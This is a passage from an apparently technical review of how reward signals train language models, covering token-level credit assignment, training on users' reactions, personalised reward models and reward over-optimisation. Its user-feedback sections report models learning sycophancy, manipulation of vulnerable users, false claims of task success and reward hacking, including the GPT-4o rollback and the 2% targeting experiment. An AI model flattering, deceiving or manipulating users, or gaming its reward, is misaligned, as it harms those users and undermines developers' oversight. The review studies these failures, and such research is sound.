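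In *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026), Dong, Li and colleagues also reweight updates, but they use the policy's attention weights instead of the reward model's. Their method, FlowTracer, treats attention as a network connecting the question to the answer. It works backwards from the answer to remove branches that never reach it, then sends one unit of flow from the question and measures how much passes through each token. Training gives more weight to the 40% of tokens with the most flow. This adds 2.2–4.5% to the training time.

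To test whether these tokens matter, the researchers blocked attention to 20% of the tokens in solutions to school mathematics problems and had the model continue. The answer changed in 45.9% of cases when they blocked the tokens with the most flow, 29.5% when they blocked random tokens, and 14.9% when they blocked those with the least. So tokens with more flow tend to have more influence on the answer. But many of the high-flow tokens are punctuation marks, line breaks and variable names, and a comma can carry a lot of information without being a better choice than the alternatives. Dong and colleagues still report consistent gains on mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

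### Deriving DPO from the best policy

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also produces token rewards. It starts from the earlier formula that gives the score in terms of the best policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

In the Bradley-Terry model, only the gap between two responses' scores matters, so Z(x) cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log(π*(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)) − β log(π*(B | x) / π_ref(B | x))),

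where σ is the logistic function. DPO puts the policy it is training in place of π* and minimises −log P over people's comparisons, where A is the response they chose. If β is 0.1 and the policy makes A twice as likely as the reference model does and B half as likely, it predicts that people prefer A 53% of the time. Training widens the gap until the predictions fit the data.

Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one with the same weight, so every token in a response gets the same multiplier, as in REINFORCE. But if both responses begin with the same words, the increase and decrease for those words cancel exactly, and only the tokens from the first difference onwards contribute to the update.

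The score implied by the policy is a sum over the response's tokens:

β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = Σ β log(π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)).

Each term is positive if preference training made the token more likely and negative if it made it less likely. For the best policy, the terms have an exact meaning, which follows from the steering formula given earlier. Define the value of a partial text as

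V = β log E[e^(r(x, y)/β) | text so far],

where the average covers the reference model's possible endings. The term for a token is then the value after the token minus the value before it. This is another case of potential-based shaping, with V as Φ, and the total is the score minus β log Z(x).

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) proves that this form can represent any set of token rewards, apart from differences that don't affect the best policy or the predicted preferences. Although DPO's usual derivation treats the whole response as one action, a perfectly trained DPO model would still contain correct token advantages. With limited data, the comparisons constrain only the response totals, and the division among tokens depends on how well the network generalises.

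### Can a DPO model locate mistakes?

Rafailov and colleagues looked at this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model they had trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries. In the correct summary of one post, the writer had been offered $38,000 for an entry-level position. The researchers changed the salary to $250,000 and the position to a management one, then calculated the implied reward of every token. The two errors stood out, while the rewards of the other tokens changed little. The model detected the false job title even though it came after the false salary.

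The example is encouraging because the model had learned only from comparisons of whole summaries. But the researchers inspected a few summaries by eye and did not measure how often the method finds a mistake. They call for larger studies.

They also used search to test the implied rewards. If a DPO model's probabilities contain the rewards and values, searching for a more probable response is the same as searching for one with a higher score after the KL penalty. Keeping the five most probable partial summaries at each step, instead of one, raised the win rate against people's preferred summaries by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell.

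The theory also explains why DPO often makes the preferred responses less likely. On text that the reference model writes, the average implied score is −β × KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is zero before training and negative once the trained model differs from the reference model. If developers have first fine-tuned the reference model on the preferred responses, as they often do, its typical text resembles those responses, so their average probability has to fall. DPO can still work, because the rejected responses only need to become less likely by a larger factor. But a negative token reward does not necessarily mean the token was a mistake.

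### RTO and PRIME

Reinforced token optimisation (RTO) uses the log-ratios of a DPO model as token rewards for PPO. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) gives RTO's reward for token t as β log(π_φ(yₜ | …) / π_ref(yₜ | …)), where π_φ is the DPO model, trained on comparisons. RTO therefore requires DPO training before reinforcement learning, and *S2T-RLHF* objects that it also inherits DPO's limitations.

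If PPO used only these rewards, with a KL penalty of the same strength β, its objective would be −β × KL(π ‖ π_φ), so the best policy would be the DPO model. For the best policy to improve on the DPO model, PPO must use a different penalty or an additional reward.

PRIME applies the same log-ratios to tasks with right and wrong answers. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) start with two copies of a fine-tuned language model. One stays fixed as the reference, and the other becomes the reward model. The reward model's implied score for a complete response is the sum of its token log-ratios, and the logistic function converts that sum into a predicted probability that the answer is correct. After each batch, a checker marks the policy's answers right or wrong, and the reward model learns from those marks. It can therefore adapt as the policy changes,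 without labels for tokens or steps.

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) had already shown that a model trained this way could score parts of a solution. In its tests on mathematics, adding labels for individual steps did not improve results further.

PRIME calculates the future token rewards and the checker's result separately, then adds them. Cui and colleagues report that, with a 7-billion-parameter policy, PRIME needed 2.5 times fewer samples than training on the checker's result alone and improved results on hard mathematics problems by 6.9%. PRIME also improved training with REINFORCE, RLOO, GRPO and PPO. Updating the reward model during training was essential.

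This is good evidence that PRIME works but weaker evidence that dividing a score helps. PRIME adds the token rewards to the checker's result, so a response's total changes and the proof about the best policy doesn't apply. Cui and colleagues also found that their model worked better as a source of rewards than as a value function. A value function only supplies a baseline, whereas rewards add the model's own score for the whole response to the total. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this additional score.

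*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* notes that PRIME works only where the outcome is either right or wrong. Its own method learns rewards for whole steps of an agent's task from comparisons, which don't need such a clear result.

### What SCAR and RED achieve

*SCAR* reports experiments with three tasks, using five random seeds for the main results. The policy was the smallest GPT-2 for positive film reviews, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model for Reddit summaries, and a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model for following instructions. All the methods used PPO. The table gives the average score on test prompts from the reward model used in training:

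| Task | Undivided | Even split | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

The even split tests whether early rewards help even when they contain no information about which words mattered. It beat the undivided score on two tasks, but only by about as much as the undivided results varied between runs (0.86 for reviews and 0.11 for summaries). It did clearly worse on instructions. SCAR's advantage therefore doesn't come just from spreading the reward out.

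The higher scores only partly reflect better text. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred SCAR's summaries to those from training on the undivided score 61.2% of the time. Their scores differed by 2.75, which on the Bradley-Terry scale corresponds to a preference of about 94%, so most of the extra score made little difference to the judge. The match was much closer on instructions, where the gap of 0.38 corresponds to 59% and GPT-4 Turbo preferred SCAR's responses 56.3% of the time.

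SCAR also reached higher rewards on film reviews at the same distance from the reference model. On summaries, the phrase version reached a higher reward than the other methods for the same GPU time, while the single-token version reached a lower reward than ABC. These GPU-time comparisons come from one run per method.

Li and colleagues tested RED on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Here GPT-4 compared each trained model's responses with those from before reinforcement learning. The last two columns give the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses:

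| Task and model | Score, undivided | Score, RED | GPT-4 margin, undivided | GPT-4 margin, RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA | 1.46 | 3.48 | 2.0 | 39.0 |
| Questions, Llama 3 | 3.97 | 5.63 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Questions, Qwen2.5 | 4.16 | 4.50 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA | 0.218 | 0.222 | 15.0 | 33.0 |
| Summaries, Llama 3 | 1.88 | 1.99 | 59.5 | 57.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 | 0.62 | 1.67 | 31.0 | 44.0 |

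RED scored higher in all six cases, but GPT-4's evaluations showed a clear improvement in only three. With Llama 3, the newer of the two Llama models, the margin barely changed on either task.

Dividing the score among tokens can also shift the balance between two scores when training combines them. Li and colleagues used one reward model for helpfulness and another for harm. With PPO and a simple combination of the two, RED raised the share of safe responses from 50% to 55% for LLaMA and from 58% to 65% for Llama 3. With RLOO, it raised LLaMA's helpfulness score from 1.33 to 2.27 but lowered its share of safe responses from 44% to 37%.

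RED seems to tolerate random errors in the token rewards. The researchers added noise as large as the rewards' own variation within a response, then adjusted the last reward to keep the total the same. RED still beat the undivided score. This is a fairly easy test, because noise unrelated to the choice of words averages out over many responses. A division that consistently rewards the wrong words would do more damage.

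### Does finer division amplify noise?

*S2T-RLHF* argues that reward scores are noisy, and that dividing a score too finely turns the reward model's quirks into strong signals for particular tokens. Sentences are a safer unit, and people can judge them more easily than tokens. The method also divides the score among tokens, but it limits how far their advantages can differ.

The paper tests this with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 policy and three random seeds. These are its results for the first 1,000 training steps and for steps 5,000 to 6,000:

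| Division | Jumps in the objective, early | Jumps in the objective, late | KL divergence, late | Variance of scores, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0113 | 0.0111 | 0.0052 | 0.24 |
| Sentences only | 0.0013 | 0.0087 | 0.0062 | 0.40 |
| Tokens only | 0.0062 | 0.0095 | 0.0090 | 0.43 |
| Sentences, then tokens | 0.0010 | 0.0072 | 0.0084 | 0.45 |

Training was smoothest with the two-stage division, but leaving the score undivided gave the lowest divergence late in training and the least variable scores. The tokens-only version had smaller jumps than the undivided score, which doesn't fit a simple rule that finer division makes training noisier. The differences in jump size between methods are also smaller than the reported variation in the jumps.

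The argument has better support at a higher learning rate, where the tokens-only version drifted from the reference model fastest. In an example run at that rate, the rewards under ABC and SCAR fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run, while S2T-RLHF remained stable. A single run can't show how common such failures are.

The method may not need to identify the right sentences. Against undivided PPO, the full method won 53.3% of comparisons and lost 38.3%, while a version that gave every sentence an equal share won 51.4% and lost 38.8%. Training the token network in advance didn't improve stability, and the researchers conclude that the stability comes from the structure and limits of the division. That would also explain why a method with biased updates can work, since its main effect may be to moderate the updates rather than direct them more precisely.

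MA-RLHF groups several tokens into one larger action, which *S2T-RLHF* calls a macro action. This avoids dividing the score finely and shortens the chain of decisions. With PPO's usual λ of 0.95, grouping tokens in fives turns a distance of 100 tokens into 20 actions, which raises the weight of the final score from about 0.6% to about 36%. *S2T-RLHF* criticises MA-RLHF for fixing its groups in advance, so they may not match the units of meaning. The success of grouping would be consistent with the noise argument, but the shorter chain could equally explain it.

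In mathematics too, adding up imperfect rewards lets errors accumulate, and a policy can exploit steps that get undeserved high rewards, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). A method called PURE therefore puts most of the weight on the lowest-scoring step. This suits a proof, where one false step is enough to invalidate the argument, but not a film review, where a strong ending can make up for a slow start.

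### Larger models and tests by other groups

Three groups have tested ABC against their own methods, with different results. In Li and colleagues' question-answering experiments, ABC did worse than the undivided score. With LLaMA, the average reward was −0.43 for ABC and 1.46 for the undivided score. With Llama 3, it was 2.48 for ABC and 3.97 for the undivided score. ABC also did slightly worse on summaries. Li and colleagues suspect that attention doesn't capture what determined the score.

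In *SCAR*'s experiments, the judge preferred SCAR's summaries to ABC's 60.3% of the time and to those produced with the undivided score 61.2% of the time, which suggests that ABC and the undivided score worked about equally well. *SCAR* also reports that ABC put much of the reward near the end of a text, including on the final full stop. Early words therefore get little more information than they would from an undivided score.

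The results in *S2T-RLHF* are more favorable to ABC. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, S2T-RLHF beat undivided PPO by 58.1% to 28.4%, ABC by 50.9% to 31.8%, and SCAR by 45.6% to 35.3%. The rest were ties. The figures for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model were nearly the same. These margins suggest that ABC was better than the undivided score and that SCAR was better than ABC, although the paper reports no direct comparison between them.

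With the larger Gemma model, SCAR did about as well as S2T-RLHF. A separate reward model rated S2T-RLHF above PPO with an undivided score in 51.1% of comparisons and below it in 39.5%, but S2T-RLHF beat SCAR by only 45.8% to 44.1%. On AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, SCAR beat S2T-RLHF by 49.6% to 44.4%. These results support the finding that SCAR can improve on an undivided score, but not the claim that the score has to be divided among sentences before tokens.

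Developers of competing methods ran all these tests, and they have more reason to tune their own method than the others. The largest policy trained with ABC, RED, SCAR or S2T-RLHF in these experiments had 9 billion parameters, which is smaller than leading models. Cui and colleagues observed in 2025 that the leading models relied mainly on checks of the final result and had not yet shown meaningful progress with more detailed rewards.

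The responses in SCAR's experiments were also short, with limits of 24 tokens for film reviews, 53 for summaries and 256 for instructions. The experiments therefore don't show whether SCAR helps on long tasks. RED's developers don't expect their token rewards to help much with mathematics or programming, where the useful unit is a step of reasoning.

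## Can real users' reactions serve as the score?

Most of the human judgements described so far came from people developers paid to compare responses. A chatbot with millions of users also collects reactions from the people it is meant to serve, at almost no cost. Developers can turn these reactions into a score, and in a live test at Meta, training on such a score increased the number of favorable reactions. But users react for many reasons other than the quality of a response, and a policy can learn to exploit those reasons.

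### Paid raters and users

Paid raters judge whatever the developer assigns, follow written instructions and usually see two or more responses to the same prompt. Users ask questions they care about and may later find out whether the answer worked, but they have no instructions, usually see only one response and rarely react to it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot receive a "love" reaction, a heart emoji. They argue that such reactions are still worth using because raters follow researchers' guidelines, which may not match what users want.

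Users leave many other signals. They press thumbs up or thumbs down, edit a draft before using it, ask for a new answer, write a comment, complain in their next message, keep chatting, or come back the next day. Most of these signals are ambiguous. For example, someone may continue a conversation because it is interesting or because the first answer was useless.

Meta's researchers wanted a signal that was frequent enough to learn from, easy to interpret and related to long-term satisfaction. They checked which first-day reactions correlated with a new user still being active 8 to 14 days later. When the share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. For the same difference in thumbs up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs down, they were 7% lower. The researchers chose hearts, although the link is only a correlation, since people who already like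 the chatbot may both send more hearts and come back more often.

### Predicting who will send a heart

The team collected a million examples from real conversations. Each contained up to ten turns of history, the latest prompt, the response and a label for whether the response had received a heart. Because hearts are rare, the researchers raised the share of examples with one to 10%. They then trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to predict the label, and used its predicted probability of a heart, called P[Love], as the score. Every response without a heart counted as a negative example, even though satisfied users usually don't react.

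Given one message that had received a heart and one that had not, the model scored the first higher 85% of the time. The two messages answer different prompts, which makes the task easier. If one is a fond farewell and the other an answer about tax, for example, the model can rank them correctly by recognising which kind of conversation people send hearts in.

To measure how much accuracy a reward model loses without pairs, Han and colleagues took a public set of comparisons, discarded one response from each pair and labelled the other as good or bad. A reward model trained on these single responses was about 3% less accurate at choosing between two responses than one trained on full pairs, and the gap became marginal after 100,000 examples. Real reactions are probably harder to learn from, because the labels in this test came from raters who had compared two responses to the same prompt,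 whereas a heart from a user also depends on the topic and the user's mood.

P[Love] predicted how users would react to new models. The researchers calculated its average on 10,000 fixed prompts for each of ten versions of the chatbot. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta had tested each version on users. But nobody had trained those versions to earn hearts, so the result doesn't show that the score remains reliable once a policy optimises it.

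### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

The researchers next trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three reward models. Two scored helpfulness and safety, based on paid annotators' judgements, and the third was P[Love]. Each had its own set of prompts. The Llama model generated four responses to a prompt, and the researchers trained it, under a KL penalty, on the one that the relevant reward model scored highest. The weights were always 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and either 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for P[Love].

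Meta then assigned users at random to one of the three models, and each model answered at least a million prompts:

| Weight of P[Love] | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts per million messages rose from about 1,000 to 1,097 at the lower weight and 1,280 at the higher one. The 95% confidence intervals for these increases are 0.7% to 18.7% and 18.7% to 37.4%, respectively. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the intervals are calculated as if every prompt were independent, although one user may send many. The smaller increase might be due to chance, but the larger one would be hard to explain that way.

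Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little on a Bradley-Terry scale because its zero point is arbitrary. With a drop of 0.25, raters would probably prefer the original model's response about 56% of the time.

The most visible change was in tone. Responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. P[Love] was poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, which users seldom like. Filtering the training data barely reduced the bias against refusals, so the team relied on the separate safety score to counteract it.

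The models also learned to say goodbye more often. People often send a heart as they leave, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Both models trained on hearts ended responses with a follow-up question about half as often as the original model. At the higher weight, the model sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to a user whose messages made no sense. The researchers didn't find this repetition at the lower weight, but the use of "bye" still nearly tripled.

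P[Love] correctly predicted that farewells receive more hearts. But a farewell often receives a heart because the conversation has gone well, and ending the conversation sooner does not make it better. The researchers suggest counting P[Love] only when the helpfulness score is high, which should allow a goodbye where the user expects one. They don't report whether users of the new models were more likely to come back, although a main reason for choosing hearts was their link with users staying.

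### CharacterFlywheel: ranking samples instead

Another team at Meta tried several of the same signals and decided against optimising them directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's goal was to increase engagement, meaning how regularly and how much people used the characters. In week-long tests, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, by up to 8.8% for regularity and 19.4% for amount of use.

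The main reward model learned from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two responses. Smaller models predicted whether users would reply within ten minutes, send a heart, press thumbs up or thumbs down, or write a comment. The predictions for replies and thumbs up broadly agreed with the main reward model about which versions were better, but the team found them too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning.

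The timing of users' reactions is part of the problem. Users often leave a clarifying question unrated and give their thumbs up to the final answer, so the predictor favors long answers over questions. They also tend to press thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, so the predictor rewards flattery.

The predictors also relied too much on information other than the response. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies widely between tasks, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor can often guess the reaction by recognising the task. It can also rely on how satisfied the user seemed in earlier turns. Comparing several responses to the same prompt should remove some of this error, because they share the same task and history. But a predictor that has learned mainly from the task and history doesn't help much in choosing between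 those responses.

The team therefore used the predictions for replies and thumbs up only as extra scores in rejection sampling. This method samples n responses to each real user's prompt and fine-tunes the model on the best one if it scores above a threshold. Rejection sampling can only select from responses that existing models write, whereas reinforcement learning can keep moving the policy towards whatever scores highest.

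Ranking samples does not give complete protection. Han and colleagues also trained on the best of four responses, but they repeated this for about 10,000 steps, and on P[Love]'s own prompts they selected the best response by P[Love] alone. In CharacterFlywheel, the reactions only supplemented the annotators' preferences, so they can't explain much of the gains in engagement.

A failed release had made Nie and colleagues more cautious. The reward model scored version 12 higher than its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal conversations. When the team tested version 12 on real users, use of the characters fell by 2.9%. After that, the researchers aimed for a win rate of about 60% and treated anything above 65% as a warning.

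### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards for an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

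The thumbs ratings were one of several changes, along with better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, although reward models based on paid raters' choices can teach flattery too. OpenAI thought the thumbs ratings had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable responses. It's unclear from this episode how much of the increase in flattery they caused.

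Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests of behavior, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. A small live trial suggested that users liked the new model. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so this one relied partly on the same reactions that training had just rewarded. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the favorable user data, and later called this "the wrong call".

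In response, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when its metrics are good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give testers' impressions more weight and offer an optional trial phase for interested users. It did not announce that it would stop training on thumbs ratings. In its first statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, went further and called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

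### Users' ratings of harmful conversations

Ratings of Anthropic's Claude point to a similar problem. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a language model to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI, received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

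Ratings were also above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users had acted on the AI's words or judgements against their own values, often because those users had already expressed regret. So thumbs ratings can reflect harm the user has noticed, but not a false belief the user still holds. The data don't show whether the same people would have preferred a better response, and people who leave ratings may differ from other users.

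The researchers also tested a standard reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful deference, sampled 32 responses to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used the reward model to select among them. This barely changed how often the responses were harmfully deferential. The reward model was therefore less biased toward harmful deference than the raw thumbs ratings, but it did little to prevent it.

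### Learning which users to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens if a policy trains on reactions like these over and over. They used Llama 3 8B, a small model that had already been through safety training, and had other language models play the users. The experiments had four settings, with almost 130,000 opening situations between them:

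| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking travel with a broken tool | Not hearing about the error | To claim success or discourage the booking |
| Advice on a risky action | A harmful choice that felt good at first | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse extreme views |

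In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, and the researchers kept the best- and worst-rated conversations. They then trained the model on these using Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which needs good and bad examples but doesn't need them to be paired. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

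The researchers then made only some of the therapy users responsive to manipulation. Even when only 2% of users were responsive, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else suitable advice. It could identify them from their background information, which implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model also learned to target these users when their background information did not describe them this way.

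To see why so few users are enough, suppose that 2% give 1 for encouragement and 0 for good advice, while the other 98% do the reverse. Encouraging everyone earns 0.02 on average, and advising everyone well earns 0.98. Encouraging only the 2% and advising the rest well earns 1.00. Training therefore rewards a model that can recognise the 2% for treating them differently, and the average score rises by only 0.02, which a developer could easily overlook. Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its response.

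Ordinary safety measures worked poorly. Mixing in safety data made little difference, even at 75% of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying about success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and with 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model's results were the same as before training.

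These experiments show that a policy can learn manipulation from feedback that rewards it, but not how often real users give such feedback. The researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, and they acknowledge that the advice setting was unrealistic. They argue that the 2% result makes realism less important, because a policy could learn manipulation even if only a small minority of users rewarded it.

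### Whose preferences does a pooled score follow?

Even honest, harmless preferences conflict, and a single score resolves each conflict the same way for everyone. Suppose that 70% of users prefer short answers and 30% prefer long ones, and that everyone supplies the same number of comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model gives short answers a score 0.85 higher. If β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of a short answer by about 4,800, so the users who prefer long answers almost always get short ones.

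When reactions are voluntary, training on them can favor the preference of a minority. Suppose 70% of users like short answers and send a heart for 1 in 1,000 of them, while the other 30% like long answers and send a heart for 5 in 1,000. Short answers then receive hearts 0.07% of the time (70% of 0.1%) and long answers 0.15% of the time (30% of 0.5%). A policy trained on hearts would therefore write long answers, even though most users prefer short ones.

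Disagreement also makes it hard to see what a pooled reward model has learned. Nie and colleagues asked three annotators to choose the more engaging of two replies. Training raised a reward model's accuracy from 67% to 71% on pairs where all three agreed, but its accuracy on labels from one randomly chosen annotator stayed at 59–60%. The model had learned the preferences that people share, which do little to predict one person's choices when people disagree.

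*The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 95 papers and concluded that it was still unclear how to collect feedback on subjective preferences without bias. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users.

### Personal reward models

Training a separate reward model for each person would ordinarily take thousands of comparisons, far more than most people will provide. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, reduce the number by assuming that everyone cares about the same few qualities in different proportions. Their method, PReF, gives user i the score

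rᵢ(x, y) = λᵢ₁φ₁(x, y) + λᵢ₂φ₂(x, y) + … + λᵢⱼφⱼ(x, y),

where φ₁ to φⱼ are base scores shared by all users and the λs are the user's own weights. Suppose there are two base scores, for brevity and formality. A short, casual reply gets 2 and −1, and a long, formal one gets −1 and 1. For a user with weights of 1 and 0.5, the totals are 1.5 and −0.5, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that this user will choose the short reply 88% of the time. For a user with weights of −0.5 and 1, the totals are −2 and 1.5, and the prediction falls to 3%.

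The researchers record which response each user chose from each pair, then look for the base scores and weights that best explain those choices, so nobody has to define the base scores in advance. The scores they found resembled familiar qualities, such as formality. Using more than six base scores brought little improvement.

For a new user, the base scores stay fixed and only the weights are unknown, so 10 to 20 comparisons are enough for a useful estimate. The method chooses each new pair to reduce uncertainty about the weights as much as possible. With 15 pairs chosen this way, it performed as well as it did with more than 40 random pairs. The personal score can then steer a model through best-of-n or the token-by-token methods described earlier.

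In a test, 28 volunteers each made 15 comparisons so that the method could learn their weights. They then made 15 more, choosing between GPT-4o's default response and a version tailored to them. They preferred the tailored version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). This is encouraging for so little data, but the volunteers did not see responses tailored to someone else, so some of the improvement may come from changes that most people would like.

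The base scores in this test came from simulated users, because few datasets have many people judging the same pairs. Simulated users may have clearer and more consistent tastes than real ones. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller gains when predicting real people's choices. Its method also gives each user a weighted mix of base scores, but it learns starting weights that adapt quickly to a new person.

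They tested it on PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with language models, using 1,287 users with about six conversations each. A pooled reward model predicted 64.4% of choices correctly, and their best personal model predicted 65.3%. None of the earlier personal methods they tried beat the pooled model. They also used judgments of Reddit post summaries from 40 people, with 50 to 100 comparisons from each. There, accuracy rose from 67.8% to 69.6%.

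Averages also hide large differences between users. For the worst-served tenth of PRISM users, a version of the method was right only about 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Some of this is probably bad luck, because there were so few choices to test per person. It may also be hard to judge whether a response suits a particular person. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), scores from reward models trained to rate personalised responses had a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings, and even trained annotators agreed only moderately.

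More accurate personal reward models would not solve the problem of manipulation, and Williams and colleagues expect it to get worse if each user has their own model. In their experiments, the policy had to pick out the vulnerable 2% of users from clues in their profiles. A personal reward model trained on such a user's reactions would score encouragement highly from the start.

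## What goes wrong when the score is pushed too hard?

Training on hearts taught Meta's chatbot to say goodbye too often, and OpenAI thinks thumbs ratings probably made GPT-4o more flattering. Reward models that learn from paid raters have similar weaknesses. A reward model is fairly accurate on responses like the ones it learned from, but it overrates some responses and underrates others. Training makes high-scoring responses more common, and a disproportionate number of those are overrated. Past some point, the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls. This is called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

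Choosing the highest-scoring response is enough to produce part of the effect. Suppose every response to a prompt is equally good, and the reward model's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of four responses is then overrated by 1.0 on average, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 by 3.2, although neither is better than the other responses.

Reinforcement learning can be very thorough at finding such errors. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes an experiment with a deliberate flaw in the score, a bonus of half a standard deviation for every response containing the word "absolutely". The 8-billion-parameter models eventually earned the bonus on almost every response, and those that reasoned before answering reached that point sooner.

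### Gao and colleagues' "gold" reward model

Asking people to judge responses at every stage of training is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, and they treated its scores as the true quality. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and measured how the gold score changed.

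The gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fit the curves well:

best-of-n: gain in gold score = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. If, for illustration, a is 0.8 and b is 0.2, the best-of-n gain peaks at 0.8 when the divergence is 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples. The gain falls to 0.6 at 9 nats and to zero at 16. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

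Larger proxies led to higher peaks in the gold score. In reinforcement learning, *a* hardly depended on the proxy's size, while *b* shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. More comparisons helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score, but going over the same comparisons four times didn't. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

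Gao and colleagues mainly blame the fall in quality on responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Random noise can't explain the fall. If the score is quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, then quality would rise half as much as the score and never fall.

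The gold model is an imperfect substitute for people. It may share errors with the proxies, since all of them are GPT-3 models, and shared errors would make over-optimisation look milder than it is. The experiment also leaves out any difference between the responses raters choose and what they really want.

### What later experiments confirmed and revised

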